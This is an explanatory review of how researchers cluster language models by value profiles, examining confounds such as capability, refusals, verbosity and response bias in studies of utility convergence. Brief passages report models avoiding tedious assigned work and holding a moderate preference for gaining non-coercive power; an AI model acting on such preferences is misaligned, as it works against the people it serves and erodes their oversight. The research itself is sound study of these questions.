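# Capability and refusal style as confounds when language models are grouped by their values

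## How language models are grouped by their values

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Dozens of developers now offer such models, and people consult them about family disputes, how to vote and moral dilemmas. Researchers therefore want to know which models give similar answers to questions about values. They usually put the same questions to every model, measure how similar the answers are, and group the models by that similarity.

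Models can fall into the same group without sharing values. Two models may answer alike because both are too weak to understand the questions, because both decline the sensitive ones, or because both write long replies that hedge so much that they take no clear position. The grouping procedure does not rule out these explanations, so anyone who wants to draw conclusions about values has to rule them out separately.

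### From answers to a tree

Researchers start with a fixed set of value-laden questions. Some take them from questionnaires made for people. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) uses policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Others create their own. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) contains 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten possible answers that represent ten cultural regions of the world.

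Next, the researchers ask every model every question, often in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. They sometimes ask a question many times, because a model may answer it differently each time. They then convert the answers to numbers. On Smartvote's scale, "no" is 0, "rather no" 25, "rather yes" 75 and "yes" 100. A model's value profile is the list of its scores. The consensus profile is the item-by-item average of all the models' profiles. It is a useful baseline because two models can resemble each other simply by both being close to the average.

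The researchers then calculate a distance between each pair of profiles, commonly as 1 minus their Pearson correlation. The correlation is 1 when two profiles rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one mirrors the other, so the distance runs from 0 to 2. If model A scores 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 on four questions, and model B scores half as much on each (0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3), their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0, even though B takes milder positions. Model C, with scores of 0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.6, has a correlation of 0.73 with both, so its distance from each is 0.27. Straight-line distance would instead put A and B 0.55 apart, because it counts B's milder positions as a difference in values.

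An algorithm builds the tree from these distances. It joins the two closest models, treats them as one unit, and repeats the process until all the models are in one tree. The tree is drawn as a dendrogram, in which the height of each join shows the distance at which it happened. In the example, A and B join at height 0 and C joins them at 0.27. Researchers can cut the tree at a chosen height to get clusters, which are groups of models whose profiles are closer to one another than to those of other models. The algorithm will return a tree for any table of distances, including a table of random numbers.

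Correlation is only one option. Rahman and Salam counted how often each of 17 models picked each region's answer, and compared the ten shares by a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two models with shares P and Q it is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ [P log(P/Q) + Q log(Q/P)],

summed over the ten regions. Identical shares give 0, and there is no fixed upper limit. Models from one developer often joined early: Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 did so at 0.0033. Yet Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 joined at 0.0032. Since each profile here consists of ten totals, two models could match closely while disagreeing about most of the individual dilemmas.

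### Forced choice and fitted utilities

Rating scales let a model answer near the middle every time. They also allow response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question says. Forced choice removes the middle option by requiring the model to pick one of two described options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world, asked which one the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The options included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A set of 500 options makes 124,750 pairs, so the researchers used a program that picks the most informative pairs to ask about. They also presented the options in both orders, so that a model that always picks "A" splits evenly on every pair and does not appear to prefer either option.

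The method for turning such choices into scores is almost a century old. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started in 1927 from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone treated the perceived excellence of each sample as something that fluctuates around a most common value, and used the share of wins to work out how far apart two samples lie on a scale. Mazeika and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They assume that the worth of each option varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and that the two options in a pair vary independently. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

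P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Take an option x with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.6, and an option y with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.8. The difference in means is 0.6, the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should pick x in 73% of trials. If both standard deviations double, the figure falls to 62% although the means have not moved.

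A program searches for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the language model's observed choices. The fitted means are the language model's Thurstonian utilities, and a list of them is one kind of value profile. Mazeika and colleagues found that these lists grow more alike as models become more capable, a pattern they call utility convergence.

Forced choice prevents answer length from affecting the scores, but capability can still affect them. In the same experiments, weaker models more often had cyclic preferences, choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. The rate of such cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. Utilities fitted to inconsistent choices are noisier, and noise in two profiles lowers the correlation between them even when the underlying preferences match, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

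### A tree of moral judgments

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, drew dendrograms for about twenty models, all now several generations old. They took their topics from two surveys of people. In the World Values Survey, people rated how justifiable 19 behaviours are, from divorce to political violence, and the researchers used the answers from 55 countries. The other survey, by the Pew Research Center, covers eight moral topics in 39 countries. The researchers wrote sentences for each country and topic, such as "In {country}, {topic} is {judgment}", and compared the probabilities a model gave to an approving ending ("always justifiable") and a disapproving one ("never justifiable"). They averaged the difference over five such pairs of endings and rescaled it to run from −1 to +1. The distance between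 two models was 1 minus the Pearson correlation of their scores over all countries and topics.

The table shows where some of the models are in the World Values Survey tree, along with their sizes and how well their scores correlated with people's answers.

| Models | Parameters | Correlation with people's answers | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-2 Large | 117 million, 774 million | 0.21, 0.01 | Join early |
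| OPT-125, Llama 3 8B, Bloom | 125 million, 8 billion, 176 billion | 0.02, 0.16, −0.05 | Form a second cluster |
| Qwen 0.5, Qwen 72, Dolly 12 | 500 million, 72 billion, 12 billion | −0.41, −0.08, −0.25 | Join at a moderate distance |
| Falcon 40 Instruct, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | 40 billion, not given, not given | 0.39, 0.54, 0.50 | Join only at the top |

The more advanced models differ from the rest in several ways at once, so the last row may not show that they hold distinct moral views. One difference is that they have had more post-training than many of the others. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides training into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. A base model, such as GPT-2, has gone through only pre-training. Asking GPT-2 for a moral judgment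 means asking which sentence ending is more likely in the text it learned from.

Mohammadi and colleagues also used two scoring methods. OpenAI does not reveal word probabilities for its chat models, so the researchers asked those models to state a number between −1 and +1 instead. They warn that scores from the two methods cannot be compared directly, yet their tree includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o alongside models scored by probabilities. Some of the distance between these two models and the others may come from the difference in method.

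The models also differ in factual knowledge. Many of the prompts ask what people in a given country believe, which is partly a question of fact. A model that has learned more about Nigeria or Sweden will come closer to the survey, and the three models in the last row have the highest correlations in the table. Size alone does not explain the tree, since Bloom, with 176 billion parameters, shares a cluster with a model about 1,400 times smaller. The grouping is also not fully consistent across questions. On the Pew topics, GPT-2 joined early with Gemma 9B, a far more recent instruction-tuned model whose answers fit the survey much better. Mohammadi and colleagues concede that their models differ in size, tuning and training data all at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

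### What else could sort the models

A confound is a property other than values that differs between models and could produce the same groups. If a school grouped pupils by their answers to a questionnaire in a language that some could barely read, the groups would partly reflect reading skill. Grouping language models by their values has four main possible confounds.

Capability could produce a group because strong models interpret the questions correctly and answer consistently, while weak ones make errors that scatter their answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models in the same value space as about 95,000 survey respondents and saw roughly this pattern, with larger closed models packed tightly together and smaller open ones spread unpredictably. Researchers can summarize capability in one score because results on different tests tend to rise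 and fall together. Psychologists call a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests a general factor. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the leading dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variance in benchmark scores. Researchers can then residualize the value scores, which means subtracting the part of each score that capability predicts and analysing what is left.

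Refusals could cause models to be grouped together, because models that decline the same questions have the same gaps in their profiles, and whatever researchers fill those gaps with counts as agreement. Barmettler replaced unusable Smartvote answers with the midpoint, 50, which is not the score of any of the four permitted answers. Refusals are also unevenly spread. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a test of 11 models on political topics, three models accounted for 84% of the 790 refusals, and every model with more than one refusal declined the "con" side more often than the "pro" side. A model's whole refusal style therefore matters: how often it declines, on what subjects and in what manner.

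Verbose models could end up in the same group because coders tend to place long answers full of disclaimers and counter-arguments near the middle of a scale, whichever way the model leans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models describe their own habits and found five separate dimensions, including guardedness and verbosity. The self-descriptions were a poor guide to behavior, as self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. But human raters and AI judges who read the models' replies agreed fairly well on which models were guarded (0.63) and which were verbose (0.53), so observers can detect the differences.

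Safety-tuning intensity, meaning how strongly post-training pushes a model to refuse, hedge or add warnings, could produce a group. Two developers who push equally hard may get similar profiles without having aimed at the same values. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that strictness of refusal is a separate dimension, almost unrelated (0.01) to a second dimension defined partly by TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer can evidently change how strict a model is without changing everything else about it.

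These properties are correlated with one another and with the model's developer. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on 116 short moral scenarios. Models from different developers differed systematically in how much weight they gave to concerns such as care, fairness and authority, but each developer's larger models were also further from the human baseline than its smaller ones. Two models from different developers may therefore differ because of the developer, the size or both.

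Asking the questions again does not help either, because repetition establishes only reliability, the share of variation in a score that would recur if the measurement were repeated. A score can be perfectly repeatable and still carry no information about the trait it is supposed to measure. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, and five of them returned the same number for every item.

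### Three views and the questions that divide them

Researchers have interpreted this kind of data in three broad ways. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the profiles reflect real preferences, which capable models come to share. A second view is that the profiles mostly record answering habits. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models on their personality questionnaire to response bias, compared with 9–16% among people. A third view is that models differ because of their developers' training choices. Rahman and Salam found that models grouped by developer more than by country, and *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) tests whether grouping by developer appears across several kinds of behaviour.

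The views can be partly true together, but they lead to different expectations on four questions:

- Does the reported convergence of preferences with scale survive correction for noise? If weak models merely give noisier answers, correlations will rise with capability even when no underlying preference changes.
- What remains of the groups after researchers remove the general capability factor? Groups that rest on developers' choices should largely survive. A defender of the first view can object that capability is what brings shared values about, so that removing it removes some of the values too.
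- How do refusals, hedging and answer length alter the groups? If answering habits hold a cluster together, it should loosen when researchers score these differently.
- Do the same models stay together when the questions, the format or the setting change? Shared values should carry over from one questionnaire to the next, and from answers to actions, while a habit tied to one response format should not.

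## The view that models share values and converge as they scale

Mazeika and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, argue that capable language models have coherent systems of values that guide their choices, and that these systems become more alike as the models improve. Many people instead assume that a model has no values of its own and only repeats biases in the text it learned from. The researchers treat this as a safety question, since a highly capable AI is more dangerous if its goals conflict with people's.

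### Coherent preferences

Here, an agent has a "value system" if its preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and transitive if they contain no cycles. When both conditions hold, there is a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. The definition does not require the agent to be conscious or to have chosen its values.

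To find out whether language models come close to this, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes that range from the trivial to the catastrophic. In one the model receives a kayak, in another global poverty falls by 10%, and in a third an asteroid devastates the Earth. They tested 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones. Each model compared 8,965 pairs of outcomes and answered each pair 20 times, 10 in each order.

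The researchers then fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers and used them to predict the model's choices on held-back pairs. If a model had no stable preferences, the predictions would be no better than guessing. Utilities fitted to a program that answered "A" or "B" at random were 50.3% accurate, while those fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o were 92.0% accurate. Across models, accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models also made more decisive choices and had fewer preference cycles.

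Even capable models sometimes favor one label regardless of which option it marks. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this bias indicates indifference when the format does not allow a tie. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Treating the "always A" answers as ties also made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

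A utility function should also cover uncertain outcomes, with the utility of a lottery equal to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. The gap between a lottery's utility and this average shrank as models' MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −0.87). The trend was weaker when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates.

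Two further experiments were meant to show that the utilities are more than a convenient summary of the answers. In the first, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the utility of an outcome from the internal activity it produced in the network. In Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the probes did little better than chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, they came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. The larger network therefore contains the information needed to rank the outcomes, but this does not establish that the model uses that information when it chooses. The failure in the small model is also hard to interpret, because a model with erratic choices gives a probe little to predict.

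The second experiment tested more directly whether models use their utilities. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility. The share of such answers rose steeply with MMLU (0.87) and passed 60% in the largest models. Weak models scored far lower, but even strong models named something other than their supposed favourite on many questions.

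### How the utilities converge

A model could have perfectly coherent preferences that no other model shares, so convergence is a separate claim. Mazeika and colleagues tested it by treating each model's 500 utilities as a vector and computing the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If one model gives four outcomes utilities of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and another gives them 1, 2, −2 and −1, the sum of the products is 8, each vector has a length of √10, and the similarity is 0.8. Adding 5 to every utility would push the similarity toward 1 without changing any predicted choice, because a model's predicted choices depend only on the differences between utilities. The measure is therefore informative only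 if each list of utilities is centred on zero, which makes it equal to the Pearson correlation.

Mazeika and colleagues arranged 21 models by MMLU score, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to GPT-4o, and displayed the similarities between them as a grid. Similarity increased toward the corner where both models in a pair were capable. To measure spread directly, they grouped each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score, calculated the standard deviation of the five utilities for each outcome, and averaged over all outcomes. For example, if five strong models give an outcome utilities of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the standard deviation is 0.14. If five weak models give it −0.9, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.66.

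This average spread had a correlation of −0.976 with MMLU. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because neighbouring groups overlap. Two models next to each other in the ranking may share four of the five models in their groups, which smooths out irregularities much as a moving average does. The spread still falls considerably, from roughly 0.6 or more among the weakest models to below 0.2 among the strongest.

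The method can produce low similarity as well as high. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer in the role of various US politicians. The resulting utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. They also collected utilities for 150 US policy proposals and plotted language models alongside more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. Most language models fell in one small region of the plot, while the politicians spread from left to right.

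The evidence for convergence has two weaknesses. First, the 21 models in the grid come from only four developers, and three of the five most capable are versions of Meta's Llama, so some of the agreement among the most capable models may come from sharing a developer. Second, each outcome is news about the world, and its value depends on what the model already believes. A model that believes cancer has been cured would place little value on hearing that it has. Mazeika and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They saw little distortion from it in practice, but they write that a common starting point would strengthen the case for convergence in particular.

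More recent work also suggests that models share values. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by having each model choose which of two it would rather support, trust or see gain influence. The models include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, each from a different developer. According to *The One-Word Census* (2026), the dashboard shows that the models' rankings are almost identical. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and finds that they share a profile favouring safety and autonomy over excitement and privacy, with a few model-specific departures.

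*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews work by Ren and colleagues (2026), who found that models' comparisons of their own past conversations became more coherent with scale. Across 42 models, these comparisons correlated at 0.47 on average with what the models reported about their own wellbeing, and the two measures agreed better in more capable models. This convergence is between two measures of the same model rather than between models, and two models could each be consistent in this way while liking different things.

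### Choices that lead to work

In most of these experiments, the model's choice has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from 10 providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to name its preferred option on the first line of its reply and then start on it. Because many of the models score near the top of MMLU, the researchers ranked them instead by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a capability score from an independent testing company.

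In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, drawn from ten types with 20 questions each. Nine types came from Quora, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgments. For the tenth, called "leisure", the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had an AI write questions that would prompt similar texts. In another experiment, the models chose between 180 work assignments from nine sectors of the economy, taken from the GDPval benchmark. The researchers cut off the work after a few hundred words to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose.

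Wang and colleagues scored the options with the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's that chess federations use in the form of Elo ratings. They added a term α for a model's attachment to the first position:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E₁ − E₂ + α)/400)).

A model with no position bias picks an option rated 600 points higher 97% of the time. The gap between the top and bottom question types was typically about that size. Nearly every model chose leisure questions most often, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 tended not to choose recommending products or making ethical judgments. Among the work assignments, those from professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and those from real estate lowest.

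The researchers then compared the rankings of all 190 pairs of models by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the items.

| What the models ranked | Number of items | Median correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Question types | 10 | 0.79 |
| Individual questions | 200 | 0.63 |
| Job sectors | 9 | 0.53 |
| Individual job tasks | 180 | 0.46 |

These are substantial correlations for models from ten companies, but much of the highest, 0.79, could come from agreement on three types of question. If two models both ranked leisure first, both put recommendations and ethical judgments in the last two places, and ordered the other seven types at random, their correlation would average about 0.65. The researchers built one of those three types from the models' own writing.

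Agreement about jobs was weaker, and for several pairs of models the correlation across the nine sectors was close to zero or slightly negative. The result for any one pair is weak evidence, because the correlation between two random orderings of nine items has a standard deviation of about 0.35. A pair with moderately similar preferences could easily show a correlation near zero. The median over 190 pairs is much harder to attribute to chance.

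The results also bear on whether coherence rises with capability. On the Quora questions, models with a higher Intelligence Index had rarer preference cycles (−0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). The direction of these trends did not change when Wang and colleagues replaced the index with six other measures, including a leaderboard of human votes and the models' release dates.

Position bias, which was severe in some models, complicates this result. Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 on the job tasks, which means it favoured the first of two equally attractive tasks by odds of 257 to 1. The fitted scores exclude this bias, but the researchers counted cycles in the raw choices, where the bias alone can create them. When they left out the models with an α of 200 or more in either direction, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60, and its rank-based version (−0.43) was no longer statistically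 significant. For job tasks the correlation was only −0.25 (p = 0.42), so the 13 remaining models give no good evidence of a trend.

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a model with cyclic preferences incoherent whatever the reason. That is a fair way to define coherence. But defenders of the convergence view want to conclude that capable models have better-organized values, and a trend that disappears when position-biased models are excluded may show only that capable models read both options before they answer. Models that reason before answering did have much smaller position biases on average.

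In the job tasks, weaker models also agreed more with other weaker models, and stronger models with other stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that weak and strong models may have gone through different kinds of training, or that certain preferences may emerge only with capability. The second explanation fits the convergence view, but different training could explain the pattern without convergence, since developers have changed their methods over time. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the weaker models in the sample are mostly older.

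A third experiment offered models shorter and longer versions of the same task. Some tasks were tedious (sorting words alphabetically) and others creative (writing metaphors). Models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference grew with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that do not, though the second was not statistically significant. More capable models are therefore moving toward avoiding tedious tasks, and their developers have no obvious reason to want that.

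When the researchers stopped offering options, the models converged only partly. Told to write about anything, they produced 400 essays, and an AI annotator labelled 84% of them "contemplative". But they chose different activities when given free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models that state similar preferences may still act differently.

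### An earlier network of moral similarity

Before either of these projects appeared, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) compared models using a method from economics. Each of 39 models answered five moral questions 161 times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions included whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for the good of society. The models answered freely only in the first round. After that, they had to pick one of 100 preset sets of five answers. The sets obeyed a kind of budget, which changed from round to round, so that moving further on one question meant moving less on another.

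Economists test whether a shopper's purchases at different prices are consistent with a single set of preferences. Seror measured this kind of consistency in 39 language models and compared each model with 1,000 simulated datasets of random choices. Seven models were more consistent than at least 95% of the simulations, compared with about two expected by chance. The other 32 models did not meet this threshold.

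To measure how similar these seven models are, Seror ran 500 draws in which a program took 20 choices from each model and grouped the models so that one set of preferences could roughly account for all the choices in a group. The similarity of two models is the share of draws in which they landed in the same group. It ranged from 24% to 48%, averaging about 30%. When Seror linked every pair with a similarity of at least 25%, six of the seven models were all connected to one another. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest model whose size is known.

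The convergence view predicts that a small model will be an outlier. However, the next model to separate from the others as Seror raised the threshold was Llama 3 70B, which is 70 times larger and comes from the same developer. At 35%, neither Llama model had any links left. Seror attributes this to differences in training data or post-training at Meta, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of developer from that of size. The similarity score is also indirect. Seror points out that two models can make quite different choices and still land in the same group, as long as one set of preferences could have produced both sets of choices.

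### Shared training data as the cause

If models from competing companies do come to share values, the cause may be their pre-training text, which overlaps heavily between developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect so, and propose that large models, which tend to develop similar internal representations of facts, do the same with evaluations. On this hypothesis, a more capable model absorbs more of what the shared text implies about what is good and bad, so its values end up closer to those of other capable models. They argue that this is more than a bias in the training data, because a bias is usually a simple lean in one direction, while utilities rank hundreds of unrelated outcomes consistently and predict what a model will choose.

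Seror also traces the common core of the models' moral answers to their training text, but concludes only that they may be reproducing the moral norms that dominate that text, without any moral reasoning of their own.

The direct way to test the hypothesis is to compare base models. Mazeika and colleagues used chat models for most of their experiments, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of base models as a limitation. The closest evidence concerns metaphors, not values. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that base models from different developers already favour the same stock metaphors. Their answers were most uniform when the researchers prompted them to respond as assistants. Models may therefore acquire common tendencies in pre-training and may show them more when they take on the assistant role.

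Wang and colleagues found some shared preferences that are hard to explain as something developers would reward. The models avoided tedious work and preferred abstract reflection to practical questions, even though companies sell them to do that work and answer those questions. If no developer trained for these preferences, a common origin in pre-training is more plausible. Other shared preferences look like products of post-training. The models favoured questions where they could be very helpful, and avoided obscene questions and those where an answer might do harm.

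An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues suggests that post-training can greatly change a model's utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model play people with profiles from US census data, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. On new questions, Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If so little training can change a model's utilities this much, similar pre-training is not enough to keep models similar. Developers must also either leave the utilities mostly alone or push them in the same direction, and in that second case post-training explains part of the convergence.

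### What the agreement has to be about

The view is right only if capable models agree about what matters and the rise in agreement doesn't come only from better measurement. Weak models may agree less because their answers are noisier. If that were the whole explanation, a noisy model should agree more with a precise one than with another noisy one, and the pattern among the job tasks is some evidence against this. Capable models may also have learned which answers people approve of, which would produce agreement without shared values.

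The correlation between models also depends on which outcomes they are asked about. Almost anyone would prefer a fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact, and a list with many such outcomes will produce high correlations even between people who disagree about politics and religion. Suppose that two models give identical utilities to 400 uncontroversial outcomes and unrelated utilities to 100 contested ones. If the contested utilities are centred on the middle of the scale, with half the standard deviation of the others, the overall correlation is still about 0.94. A researcher who saw only that figure would conclude that the models have nearly the same values, even though their utilities for the contested outcomes are unrelated.

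A change in the content of the preferences would be more persuasive evidence. Mazeika and colleagues labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and correlated these labels with each model's utilities. More capable models were more strongly opposed to coercive power (correlation with MMLU: −0.64), but their moderate preference for non-coercive power hardly changed with capability (0.12). If capable models merely gave cleaner answers, both tendencies should have strengthened.

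## The view that value profiles mostly record answering habits

A language model can answer questions in a regular pattern without responding to their content. Meyer and colleagues argue that most models do this on psychological tests, so their published profiles are largely a product of the tests. If the same holds for values, two models may share a cluster because they lean toward the same end of a scale, and some of the reported convergence may come from shared answering habits.

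### How reversed statements expose a habit

Some people tend to agree with any statement put to them, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. The standard precaution is to word some questionnaire items in reverse. On a scale for neuroticism, a proneness to worry and distress, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score (a forward-keyed item), and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it (a reverse-keyed item). An anxious person agrees with the first and rejects the second, while an acquiescent person agrees with both.

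Meyer and colleagues turn this into a model of how respondent i answers item j:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, bᵢ is the response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean answer to forward items is then F = θ + b and the mean answer to reverse items is R = 2m − θ + b, which gives an estimate of each part:

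θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I worry" and "I keep my cool". The midpoint is 3, so its bias estimate is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = +1, and its trait estimate is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, the midpoint. A model that answers 4 to the first and 2 to the second has a trait estimate of 4 and a bias estimate of 0.

The same reasoning applies to a group of respondents. A stronger trait raises F and lowers R, whereas a stronger bias raises both. If trait and bias vary independently, the covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation between F and R therefore indicates that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive correlation indicates that they differ mainly in bias. When noise is negligible, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation.

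### Results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 chat models a personality inventory covering the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They put each item in a fresh conversation and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlation between forward and reverse means ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. By the formula above, these correlations give the bias shares mentioned earlier, 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number for every item lowers the models' correlations only to between +0.55 and +0.74.

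The correlations hardly changed when the researchers kept only reverse-keyed items without a negation. This suggests that misread negations were not the main cause, even though language models handle "not" unreliably and reverse-keyed items often contain it.

Better models have less of this bias, though the evidence on size is weak. Among the 46 open models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the amount of bias and the logarithm of size ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with 46 models a correlation must reach about 0.29 in magnitude to be significant, so a modest decline could easily go undetected. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, had less bias. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about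 twice as large on openness and extraversion.

Most of the 56 models are open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, and many are much smaller, while the dispute about shared values concerns the most capable models. The ten proprietary models are too few to estimate the bias share separately, and Meyer and colleagues treat their results for that group as descriptive. The headline figure of 81–90% therefore describes a mixed population in which weak models account for much of the spread, and it may not extend to the most capable models.

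A second qualification is that the percentage is a share of the differences between models. If every model had the same strong trait, the trait would contribute nothing to those differences, and even a slight bias could account for nearly all of them. Someone who believes that capable models have the same values would therefore expect a high bias share. However, the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint on every trait, which weighs against that reading because a respondent who ignores the content would end up there too.

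A model might also have good reason to choose the midpoint. Items such as "I like to go to parties" assume a body and a social life, so a language model that takes them seriously has nothing to report. It can have a view on euthanasia or taxation without having either. Personality and risk items are not value questions, and Meyer and colleagues list the restriction to two domains as a limitation.

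### Making a profile by choosing the items

Researchers usually flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before they average, so that a high score always means more of the trait. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average becomes

score = θ + b(1 − 2p).

The model in the example has a trait of 3 and a bias of +1. It scores 4 on a neuroticism scale with only forward-keyed items, which makes it look anxious, and 2 on one with only reverse-keyed items, which makes it look calm. With equal numbers of each, the bias cancels and the score is 3. Anyone can therefore make a model appear anxious, bold or cautious by choosing the items, without changing the model or its answers.

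Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice, once on forward items and once on reverse items, and the two profiles differed visibly even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The average bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The comparison with people overstates the gap, because averaging over thousands of people also cancels out their individual habits.

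The usual check on a questionnaire, Cronbach's alpha, doesn't catch the problem. It measures how closely the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together across respondents, and 0.7 is a common minimum. Items that measure the same trait move together, but an answering habit produces the same pattern if all the items are keyed in the same direction. The researchers examined 29 instruments: the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking, which included both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but around zero on balanced ones. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

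Whether a habit also creates clusters depends on how researchers prepare the data. Suppose three models with no trait and biases of +1, +0.5 and −1 answer two forward and two reverse items. After flipping, their profiles are (4, 4, 2, 2), (3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5) and (2, 2, 4, 4). The first two correlate at 1 and the third correlates at −1 with both, so a dendrogram would show two completely separate groups based only on bias. Correlating the unflipped answers avoids this, because adding a constant to every answer leaves a correlation unchanged. Bias can still create clusters if researchers use straight-line distance, or if they correlate scores for broader dimensions and some dimensions contain more reverse-keyed items than others.

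Models still differ systematically once the bias is removed. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, concrete or masculine each word is. Wulff also co-wrote the study of 56 models. The analysis splits each rating into a part that all models share, a constant lean for each model, the model's own reaction to that word, and noise. These word-specific reactions made up 16.9% of the variance on average, compared with an estimate of less than 0.04% in simulations that contained none. A model's reactions on one quality were also easier to predict from its own reactions on the other 13 than from another model's.

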